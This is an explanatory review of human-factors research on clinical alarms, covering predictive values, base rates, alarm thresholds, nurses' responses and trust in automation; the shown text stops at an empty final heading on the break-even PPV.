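# Likelihood displays and alarm reliability information in clinical alerting: what the human-factors evidence shows about appropriate reliance

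## What do an alarm's accuracy figures mean?

A clinical alarm is a signal from a medical device or computer program that a patient may need attention. Many of these signals are false, and many true ones require no treatment, so hospital staff have to choose which to answer. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have tested two ways to help them choose. A likelihood display is an alert that shows how likely it is that something is wrong, using either a number or grades such as yellow and red. Reliability disclosure means telling users how accurate the whole system is. Both depend on a few figures that are easy to confuse.

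Suppose a patient is asleep on a surgical ward the night after an operation, wearing a pulse oximeter, which estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Staff have set its alarm to sound below 90%, and it sounds at 87% while the nurse is preparing another patient's medicine. The patient may have moved and disturbed the sensor, or may have stopped breathing for a few seconds, as many sleepers do, and be about to start again. Opioid painkillers may also be suppressing the patient's breathing, in which case a delay of even minutes could be dangerous. The nurse can go at once, look at the central screen first, or finish preparing the medicine and see whether the alarm stops. The review *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* traces this problem to 1999, when continuous oximetry spread from operating rooms and critical care to general wards.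 The wards kept the 90% limit, and both movement and self-correcting pauses in breathing then set off many alarms.

The oximeter gives a threshold alarm, which compares one measurement with a limit. Predictive alerts draw on many measurements at once. One example is version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, software inside the electronic medical record. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an alert appears when the score passes a cut-off the hospital has chosen. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version at three hospitals near Boston. Other models predict deterioration in general. Order-entry warnings appear when a clinician prescribes, and they typically concern drug interactions and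 wrong doses, according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

What counts as a true alarm differs between these systems. An oxygen alarm is about the patient's current state, and checking again can often show whether it is correct. A sepsis alert is about the next few hours, so nobody at the bedside can confirm it yet. An order-entry warning is about a hazard that may never affect the patient.

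### Four outcomes and four ratios

Once it is clear what the event is, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, set out the ratios that human-factors researchers take from this table. Two of them run down the columns:

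- Hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses). This is the share of real events that set off the alarm. Medical papers call it sensitivity.
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections). This is the share of uneventful cases in which the alarm sounds anyway. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity.

The other two run along the rows:

- Positive predictive value (PPV) = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). This is the share of alarms that are true.
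- Negative predictive value (NPV) = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses). This is the share of silences in which nothing is in fact wrong.

A false-alarm rate of 10% means that the alarm sounds in 10% of the cases where it should stay silent, not that 10% of alarms are false. If there are a great many such cases, most alarms can be false. A nurse who hears an alarm doesn't know whether it should have sounded, so she or he needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of alarms that are correct. Manzey and colleagues add that users can get some idea of the PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV) from experience, but can't observe the hit rate or false-alarm rate.

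### Why the base rate matters so much

The base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs, links the columns to the rows. Suppose a hospital uses a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate on two wards, for 10,000 cases each. Events make up 2% of cases on one ward and 20% on the other.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 1,800 |
| Misses | 20 | 200 |
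| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| Correct rejections | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| PPV | 180 ÷ 1,160 = 16% | 1,800 ÷ 2,600 = 69% |
| NPV | 8,820 ÷ 8,840 = 99.8% | 7,200 ÷ 7,400 = 97% |

The detector is identical on both wards. On the first, about five alarms in six are false. On the second, about two in three are true. Writing *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the general formula is

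PPV = *hb* ÷ [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of an event by *h* ÷ *f*, which is 9. At a base rate of 2%, the odds rise from 1 to 49 before the alarm to 9 to 49 after it, so an event is still unlikely. At 20%, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 9 to 4. Half of the detector's alarms are true when the base rate is 10%.

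The NPV moves the other way, rising as events become rarer because there are fewer to miss. Manzey and colleagues used this in the laboratory, changing only the base rate to produce conditions with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9. As the PPV rose, the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41. A high NPV can also make a system look better than it is. On the 2% ward, 98% of cases are uneventful with or without the detector, so an NPV of 99.8% is only 1.8 percentage points higher, although silence does cut the chance of an event from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 440.

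Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, conceals all of this. It is 90% on both wards.

The sepsis model's results are close to those in the worked example. Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% where 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis, which gave a PPV of 14.5% and an NPV of 98.5%. But the worked example can mislead because it holds the hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed, and these can vary between groups of patients. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), but the PPV was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%) because the false-alarm rate was about 32%, compared with under 1% in the younger group. This is presumably because sick older patients without sepsis look more like patients with it.

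A PPV also depends on what the evaluator counts. The 14.5% figure comes from counting each hospital stay as one case and using its highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues went through the stay hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the hourly count is closer to what clinicians experience, because alerts reach them one prediction at a time. The PPV also depends on how the event is defined. In Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a locally trained version of the same model had a PPV of 11.4% under the definition common in research, 6.8% under the one for US hospital quality reporting and 5.9% under the one for public-health surveillance.

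### Moving the threshold

If too many alarms are false, the obvious remedy is to make the system harder to set off. The threshold is the level of evidence at which it sounds. (With oxygen, low readings are the evidence, so moving the limit up from 91% to 92% *lowers* the threshold. In one set of home-monitoring data, described in *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, that single point raised alarms by about a third.)

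Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why moving an alarm limit to reduce false alarms increases missed events, and vice versa. Readings from patients in danger overlap with readings from patients who are fine. Some healthy sleepers dip to an oxygen saturation of 88%, while some patients in trouble still read 92%. Any limit within this overlap will misclassify some patients. Only a detector that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors. The theory calls this ability to separate them sensitivity, or *d′*.

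If the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the 90%/10% detector can be set in other ways. These are the results for 10,000 cases at a base rate of 2%:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal (low) | 99% | 41% | 2 | about 3,980 | 5% | 99.97% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 20 | 980 | 16% | 99.8% |
| Conservative (high) | 59% | 1% | 81 | 98 | 55% | 99.2% |

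At the conservative setting, more than half of alarms are true, but the system misses 81 of 200 events. The trade-off looks similar in the hospital data. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters. A cut-off of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 11%, while a higher cut-off would have caught 60% with a PPV of 20%. The higher cut-off would have produced about 23,000 fewer false alarms and missed about 1,300 more cases.

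Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best threshold:

*β* = [(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*] × [(value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit − value of a miss)].

Here *β* is how many times likelier the evidence at the threshold is when there is an event than when there is none. The best threshold is higher when events are rarer and lower when misses do more harm. The middle setting in the table has a *β* of 1, so at a base rate of 2% it is the best choice only if catching an event instead of missing it is worth 49 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. That may well be true for a patient who has stopped breathing. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*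 that designers usually make a similar assumption and set thresholds low. Their experiments, in which student pilots watched for aircraft on a collision course, show that little can be learned about the choice of threshold from a single accuracy figure. With a neutral threshold, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 encounters. With a liberal one, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. It was right 75% of the time in both cases, but the PPV fell from 78% to 72% and the NPV rose from 71% to 82%.

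### True alarms that need no action

If a sleeping patient stops breathing for a few seconds and recovers, the resulting low-oxygen alarm is true, but the nurse has nothing to do. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a literature review, sorts alarms by both technical correctness and clinical relevance. An alarm can be technically false, technically correct but clinically irrelevant, or both correct and relevant.

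OpenAnesthesia, a teaching site, gives examples from the operating room. When electrical cutting instruments disturb the heart trace, the monitor gives a false alarm for a rhythm that does not exist. The monitor also alarms when a clinician draws blood from an arterial line, because the pressure trace has changed. That change is real, but everyone in the room knows what caused it.

Under IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a decline. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) adapted this definition for hospital records by counting an alarm as actionable when staff did intervene, for example by changing a drug dose or the ventilation. Checking on the patient did not count. The adapted definition is practical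 for millions of alarms, but it would label an alarm nonactionable if staff should have intervened but didn't.

An alarm system's accuracy figure depends on whether it counts all warnings that are correct or only those that matter for the patient, and the two can differ widely. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) describes how pharmacists checked 647 order-entry warnings at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, nearly all of which the software had graded as severe. The content was correct in 535 (83%), but only 105 (16%) mattered for the patient concerned. One typical warning was about candesartan and spironolactone, two drugs that together can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The warning is pharmacologically sound but irrelevant to a patient whose potassium is normal.

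### Compliance and reliance

People respond to an alarm system both when it sounds and when it is silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls these responses compliance and reliance, terms Meyer had already used in 2001. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not acting or checking while it is silent. A nurse can easily be both highly compliant, hurrying to the bedside at every oximeter alarm, and highly reliant, never looking in on a sleeping patient as long as the oximeter is quiet.

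In principle, the PPV bears on whether to comply with an alarm, and the NPV on whether to rely on its silence. Lowering the alarm threshold usually reduces the PPV and raises the NPV, so it gives users reason to comply less and rely more.

"Reliance" also has a broader sense, the use of a system's output in general, whether the system is sounding an alarm or silent. Douer and Meyer use both senses. They define reliance as the response to silence, but later report that participants "relied less" on the less accurate of two classifiers, referring to both its red and green indications. "Appropriate reliance" uses the broader sense and means using a system's output when that improves the decision and disregarding it when it does not.

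### What a user can be given

Back at the oximeter, there are three different things that could help the nurse decide.

Reliability disclosure gives users one accuracy figure for the whole alarm system. For example, a nurse might learn in training that 16% of the system's alarms are true. This figure can inform a general policy, such as how fast to respond, but it cannot help anyone choose between two alarms because it is the same for both.

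**A likelihood display adds a grade or probability for each alert.** Suppose the software could divide the 1,160 alarms on the 2% ward into 160 red ones, of which 120 are true, and 1,000 yellow ones, of which 60 are true. The PPV across all the alarms is still 16%, but a red alarm now has a 75% chance of being true and a yellow one 6%, so the nurse has reason to treat them differently.

Many displays seem to show how likely an alarm is to be true but actually show something else. The bedside monitors in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* use red and yellow to mark an alarm's priority, which reflects how serious the problem would be if it were real. A red alarm on these monitors may be no more likely to be true than a yellow one. Scores out of 100 can similarly be mistaken for probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a sepsis score of 60 did not mean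 a 60% risk, and the PPV did not exceed 50% at any cut-off. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that catching 60% of cases required a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

Manzey and colleagues use the term "alarm validity information" for data that a user can check an alert against. A nurse can check the pulse waveform on the screen, which movement distorts, and, most importantly, the patient. Some alarms come with no such data. Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a remote smoke detector and a cockpit icing alert, where the user can only act or not act. Checking adds a third option, though it takes time from other work. It also has an advantage over a displayed probability. A program that calculates the probability from a loose sensor's readings will get it wrong, but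 a nurse who looks at the finger can see that the sensor has slipped.

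## How often are clinical alarms right, and how do clinicians respond?

Most hospital alarms require no action. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, reviewed research on what they call informativeness, the proportion of alarms that correctly convey a specific event and how hazardous it is. They put this proportion, which is close to the PPV, at between 1% and 20% across health care. Other researchers have reported figures above and below that range, partly because alarms differ and partly because researchers don't agree on which alarms to count as true.

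### Bedside monitors

Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, reviewed 24 observational studies of the monitors that track heart rhythm, oxygen, breathing and blood pressure. They counted an alarm as actionable if it warranted special attention or clinical intervention. The actionable share ran from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards and from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care, and was 1% in the only figure for a children's ward. The shares were generally higher on adult wards than in adult intensive care, which seems odd because intensive care patients are sicker. This comparison may not mean much, because the 36% came from a study of oxygen alarms alone and only four of the 24 studies met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias. A single person often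 decided which alarms were actionable.

One of the lowest rates of actionable alarms is for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can quickly kill. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all the monitor data from 461 adults in intensive care, and nurse scientists classified 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. Paine and colleagues list 0.3% of the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms as actionable.

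Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, used video to judge whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. They mounted up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. The children in intensive care were on ventilators or on drugs to support the heart and circulation. Research assistants reviewed each alarm on the recordings, and a physician checked their work. An alarm was valid if it correctly identified the patient's physiological state. A valid alarm was actionable if it led to an intervention or a bedside consultation, or if it should have done so but staff missed or misread it. The definition that Klopfenstein and colleagues use excludes these missed or misread alarms.

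| Alarm | Intensive care: valid | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: valid | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 83% | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate | 95% | 1% | 87% | 0% |
| Breathing rate | 81% | 14% | 48% | 1% |
| Blood pressure | 84% | 6% | 73% | 0% |
| Noncritical rhythm | 3% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| All 2,445 clinical alarms | 76% | 13% | 39% | 1% |

Heart-rate alarms were nearly always valid but almost never actionable, so their PPV could be 95% if it counts valid alarms or 1% if it counts only actionable ones. An oxygen alarm was about twenty times as likely to be actionable in intensive care as on the ward, so a nurse who moved between the two units would have good reason to treat the same sound differently. The figures may be somewhat low for the hospital as a whole, because the researchers first approached nurses whose patients were setting off the most alarms.

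More recent studies report broadly similar results. Klopfenstein and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report that under 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 pulse-oximeter alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The study interprets this as a sign that many were unwarranted. Duration is only a rough proxy for PPV, though, because a short dip in oxygen can be real and a slipped sensor can cause a long alarm.

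### Order-entry warnings and predictive alerts

*Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) defines the PPV of order-entry warnings as the share that were clinically relevant. It reports PPVs from 8% to 83%, mostly between 20% and 40%, although its tables include figures as low as 1.4%. Systems that used more information about the patient had higher PPVs. In one hospital, the PPV was 5.8% for basic alerts and 17% for advanced alerts, which used data such as laboratory results and the patient's other diseases.

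PPV also depended on the rule that triggered the alert. For drugs that can reduce the number of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting, alerts triggered by a count below a fixed limit had a PPV of 36%. Alerts triggered by a drop of at least half since the previous test had a PPV of 83%, though this stricter rule presumably misses some slower declines.

Predictive alerts are harder to classify as right or wrong, because one spell of illness can produce hundreds of them. *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* (Monard, Ferlay and colleagues, 2026) tested software that reads the arterial pressure wave and gives a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of low blood pressure in the next few minutes. The 40 patients were in intensive care in Lausanne, Switzerland, on continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the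 work of the kidneys. Removing fluid this way can make blood pressure fall. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards, so staff could not act on them.

An alarm required three consecutive scores of 85 or more, 20 seconds apart. It counted as true if instability followed within 15 minutes. Instability meant a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for three readings, a new or sharply increased dose of a drug to raise blood pressure, or clinical signs that the patient was not tolerating fluid removal. By these definitions, the PPV was 54.7% and the sensitivity was 99.7%.

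Those figures overstate the software's performance. Mean pressure averaged 63.4 mmHg at the moment of a true alarm, already below the limit, so many alarms duplicated the ordinary pressure reading. Monard and colleagues then counted only new alarms and new episodes, meaning those that followed at least an hour without another of the same kind. Only 33 of 147 new alarms (22.4%) came before an episode, and only 34 of 174 new episodes followed an alarm. The average warning was a little over four minutes. Counting every reading raised the software's PPV because nearly all the readings taken during one long episode scored as successes, whereas counting every prediction lowered the sepsis model's PPV.

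### What happens after the alarm

In *Nurses’ reactions to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit*, Bitan, Meyer and colleagues (2004) recorded monitors in an Israeli hospital for about 31 hours while an observer pressed a button each time a nurse treated the baby under observation. Each monitor alarmed 16.7 times an hour, for 15 seconds on average, so a nurse responsible for three babies would get about 50 alarms an hour. The average treatment took 32 seconds, so treating a baby after every alarm would take about 27 minutes of each hour.

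Nurses treated the baby within 60 seconds of 9.8% of alarms. This overstates how often alarms prompted treatment, because nurses treated the baby in 10.8% of all 60-second periods, whether or not an alarm had sounded. They may have reacted quickly to some alarms, since treatment followed within 15 seconds of 5.3% of alarms, compared with 2.7% of all 15-second periods. The difference was gone by 60 seconds.

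When an alarm lasted more than five seconds, the chance of treatment within a minute was about 19% for heart rate alarms and 20% for oxygen alarms, roughly double the usual rate. It was 40% for breathing alarms, but only eight of those lasted that long. Bitan and colleagues conclude that nurses let short alarms pass and fit their response to longer ones into the work they are already doing. Sicker babies might have both more long alarms and more treatment, so the researchers also compared each baby's treatment after alarms with the same baby's usual rate. Long alarms still raised the chance of treatment for babies who needed frequent care, but alarms and treatment were unrelated for babies who needed little.

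The observer's button recorded only hands-on care, so if a nurse looked across at the screen and decided that the baby was fine, the data showed no response. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) provides some of the missing information. Observers accompanied nine nurses on a children's ward for 61.3 patient-hours and noted the nurses' actions and reasons, counting a decision to do nothing as a response. Of the 207 responses they documented, 14 (7%) involved an intervention such as suctioning the airway or adjusting oxygen.

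The nurse was already in the room in 162 of the 207 cases. The nurse went to check on 15 of the other 45 alarms. Nurses who stayed away most often said that the alarm had been brief or that they were reassured because a parent or colleague was with the child or they had just examined the child themselves. These are sensible reasons, and nurses who relied on them were informally using information about alarm validity. But the nurses didn't assess every alarm in this way. In the sessions with monitor data, the bedside monitors logged 483 alarms, but the observers recorded only 175 responses. Twice, a nurse with several patients remarked that she could not hear the other monitors from inside one patient's room. No child went to intensive care during the observations, so the study cannot show how well the same judgments work when a patient is deteriorating.

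Prescribers also override most of their warnings, with rates of 49% to 96% in an earlier review that Carli and colleagues cite. A high override rate can reflect good judgment. If 20% to 40% of alerts are relevant, a prescriber with perfect judgment would override the other 60% to 80%. Judging the responses would require knowing which alerts prescribers overrode.

### Do more false alarms make nurses slower?

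Bonafide and colleagues looked for this directly in 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. They measured how long the nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They included only alarms that sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared this delay with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

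| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw ward data show a less consistent pattern than the model. The median response was quickest after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes, against 9.8 after fewer than 30). The delay appeared among the slower responses, where nurses answered three-quarters of the alarms within 57.6 minutes in the highest group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the lowest. The highest groups were small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was.

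The same group then ran a larger study that could make such adjustments, and the link disappeared. As Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports, it covered 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, but several other things did:

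| Circumstance | Adjusted median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 for more than two patients |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 for a year or more |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 if they had not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 with family present |

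The researchers suggest that nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to mean a life-threatening problem, and that these circumstances influence their judgment. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the hospital (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia), adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. It concludes that they were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

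That may be too generous, because fifty alarms is a small number and an average can hide a few dangerous delays. The finding may also be partly circular. If an alarm counts as actionable when staff intervene, as it did in the 2015 study, a fast response can make it more likely to be classed that way. A nurse who arrives at once may give oxygen, while one who arrives ten minutes later may find that the child has recovered and do nothing.

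### The dispute over alarm fatigue

Slow or missing responses to alarms are usually called alarm fatigue, which Klopfenstein and colleagues describe as a desensitisation of staff with many causes. One explanation is that it happens mainly because nurses hear so many alarms that they notice them less. The rival explanation is that nurses have learned how seldom the alarms are true and have adjusted their responses, which is at least partly reasonable. Rayo's research group at Ohio State University expresses this view in the title of its web page, *The problem isn’t “alarm fatigue”, it’s alarms’ low informativeness*. In their review, Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce likewise concluded that studies most often linked alarm response to informativeness, and that the literature did not support the total alarm rate as a direct influence.

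The accounts make different predictions about what would happen if a hospital changed its alarms.

| Change | If volume desensitises nurses | If nurses learn from the PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms, same PPV | Faster responses | No change |
| Same number of alarms, higher PPV | No change | Faster responses |
| Fewer false alarms, same true ones | Faster responses | Faster responses |
| Two types of alarm, one more often true | Slow responses to both | Faster responses to the more accurate type |

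If clinicians respond poorly because there are too many alarms, a hospital could help by removing alarms of almost any kind. But if the cause is a low PPV, removing true and false alarms in equal proportion would not improve their response, and more emergencies would occur without a warning.

Much of the evidence from the wards fits the learning account. Nurses responded more to long alarms than to short ones, and faster when earlier alarms had needed intervention. General desensitisation would not produce these differences. New nurses' quicker responses fit either account, since they have had less time both to learn how often the alarms are false and to become desensitised. According to the hospital's summary, responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift, which looks more like fatigue, whether from alarms or from work in general.

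The lethal-rhythm alarms don't fit either account well. Nurses answered them fastest, although such alarms seldom call for action. None of the five critical-rhythm alarms in the 2015 video study was valid, and only 0.3% of the ventricular tachycardia alarms in the adult data were actionable. Nurses probably consider how bad the event would be as well as how likely it is. This is reasonable, but it means that response times are not a simple measure of learned PPV.

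Few hospital studies have tried to separate the effect of the number of alarms from the effect of their accuracy, and two small ones in the review by Paine and colleagues suggest different reasons for slow responses. On an adult surgical ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for total alarms and 45.4 seconds for those in the bottom quarter, but exposure to false alarms made no detectable difference. This suggests that nurses slow down because of the number of alarms. In a cardiac unit, nurses responded more slowly when a smaller share of their patients' alarms was valid, which suggests that they learn how reliable the alarms are and adjust their responses. However, the slower nurses there also had sicker patients.

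Observational data are unlikely to separate the effects of high alarm volume from those of low positive predictive value (PPV), because on most wards the two are almost the same variable. On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 99% of alarms were nonactionable, so a count of nonactionable alarms was practically a count of all alarms. A patient who set off many of them had both a high volume and a low PPV.

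Workload is a third explanation that would produce the same pattern. When alarms sound for several patients, a nurse may respond slowly because she is busy with one of them, even if she is not desensitised and has concluded nothing about the alarms. Care itself also sets off alarms. According to *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit with private rooms, nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, and handling the baby had probably caused many of these. A nurse who has just spent half an hour with a patient may therefore have set off many nonactionable alarms, and she also has a good reason not to hurry back when the next one sounds.

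Programmes to reduce alarms could provide better evidence, but none of the eight that Paine and colleagues reviewed examined whether nurses then responded faster. Most also changed several things at once. One randomised trial, in a recovery room, tested a single change, lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85%. This cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients had true low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the higher limit.

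Newer studies have not filled this gap. In *Factors Associated With the Usability and Adoption of Continuous Monitoring Devices*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 clinicians in 20 countries and interviewed ten about deterioration alerts on ordinary wards. Interviewees named false alarms as a barrier to using the systems, but they could have been objecting to the number of false alarms, the proportion of alarms that were false, or both. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin have developed a validated questionnaire for alarm fatigue, but Klopfenstein and colleagues noted in 2025 that no one had yet used it to test a remedy. They also wrote that it was still unknown whether a better PPV would reduce alarm fatigue or improve responses. Laboratory researchers can vary the PPV while keeping the number of alarms the same, but a hospital could hardly do this deliberately, since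 it would have to add false alarms or silence true ones.

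## When is reliance on an alarm appropriate?

A nurse who leaves most alarms unanswered may be deciding well or badly, and response times alone aren't enough to tell which. That judgment also requires a standard for what the nurse should have done. Human-factors researchers have mostly used trust as the standard, asking whether it matches what the system can do. Decision theory compares the consequences of acting and not acting. These standards sometimes lead to different conclusions, because a person can have an accurate view of an alarm and still respond to it wrongly.

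### From trust to action

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The nurse with the sleeping surgical patient meets both conditions. She can't see the patient from the medicine room, and the patient could come to harm if the oximeter failed to sound. If she were sitting at the bedside watching the patient breathe, she would hardly depend on the oximeter, so trust would matter little.

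Other researchers have defined trust as an intention or as a behaviour. Lee and See keep these apart, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour. For the nurse, the steps might be:

1. **Belief.** She has seen the oximeter alarm many times when patients moved.
2. **Attitude.** She has little trust in its low-oxygen alarms.
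3. **Intention.** She plans to finish preparing the medicine before she goes. Her workload, the effort of going, the risk she sees for this patient and her confidence in her own judgment all affect this plan, along with trust.
4. **Behaviour.** She goes or stays. Lack of time or a wrongly configured device can still prevent her from doing what she intended.

Behaviour is therefore a poor measure of trust. A nurse who trusts an alarm completely may not respond because she is resuscitating another patient, and one who thinks the alarm is probably false may still respond because the patient is frail. Self-confidence can also affect whether people rely on an aid. In a study that Lee and See describe, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. The ward nurses who stayed away because they had just examined the child were in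 much the same position as the drivers in the familiar city.

Trust rests on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the system does, including its track record, such as the share of the oximeter's past alarms that were true. *Process* is how the system works, including the fact that movement disturbs the oximeter's sensor. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. This is a concern for the oximeter because the 90% limit came to the wards from operating rooms and critical care.

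A stated PPV describes only an alarm's performance. A nurse who also understands how the alarm works can infer that an alarm from a restless patient is more likely to be false than one from a patient lying still. Lee and See add that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, and that people form trust partly through feeling and reputation as well as analysis. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

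Trust also takes time to change. When operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, a fault affected their trust most at first, and the effect gradually faded. An equation with this kind of lag accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in their reliance. Reliance also affects trust, because people who stop using a system have fewer chances to see it work. Alarms are partly an exception, since staff hear them whether or not they respond. But a nurse who doesn't check an alarm may never learn whether it was true, so an underestimate of the alarm's reliability can last a long time.

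### When does trust fit the system?

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability in several ways, each of which has a clinical counterpart.

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. On the ward in the earlier worked example, 16% of alarms were true. A nurse who thinks half of them are true has too much trust in them, and one who thinks 1% are true has too little.
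- **Resolution** is how well trust separates different levels of capability. In the same example, 75% of red alarms and 6% of yellow ones were true. A nurse who puts these figures at 25% and 15% is right about the alarms as a whole, but sees far too little difference between the colours.
- **Functional specificity** means having separate levels of trust for separate parts of a system. In the children's intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, oxygen alarms were actionable far more often than heart-rate alarms. A nurse who simply thinks that "the monitor is usually wrong" will treat them alike.
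- **Temporal specificity** means that trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. Trust in the oximeter should fall while a colleague is turning the patient and recover once the patient is lying still.

A reliability disclosure can improve only calibration, while a likelihood display might also improve resolution. Some laboratory evidence suggests that people's trust can be functionally specific. Operators who saw one automatic controller fail did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

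### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its usual terms for using a system too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they attribute much of it to false alarms, which they say often occur because the threshold was set without considering the base rate.

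Lee and See link misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little. Their examples include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to notice a navigation fault for 24 hours before the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. With an alarm system, people can make either error both when the alarm sounds and when it is silent.

| | Misuse | Disuse |
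|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounding** | Giving oxygen because of a reading from a loose sensor | Ignoring an alarm that deserved a response |
| **Alarm silent** | Never looking in on a high-risk patient while the monitor is quiet | Repeatedly checking a low-risk patient whose monitor is dependable |

People with a trusting personality do not necessarily misuse automation. In one study that Lee and See cite, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

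Parasuraman and Riley also describe the *abuse* of automation, in which designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for the people who will work with it. Using an intensive-care alarm limit on a general ward might be an example. If so, nurses' disuse of the alarm began with a decision by designers or managers.

### The break-even PPV

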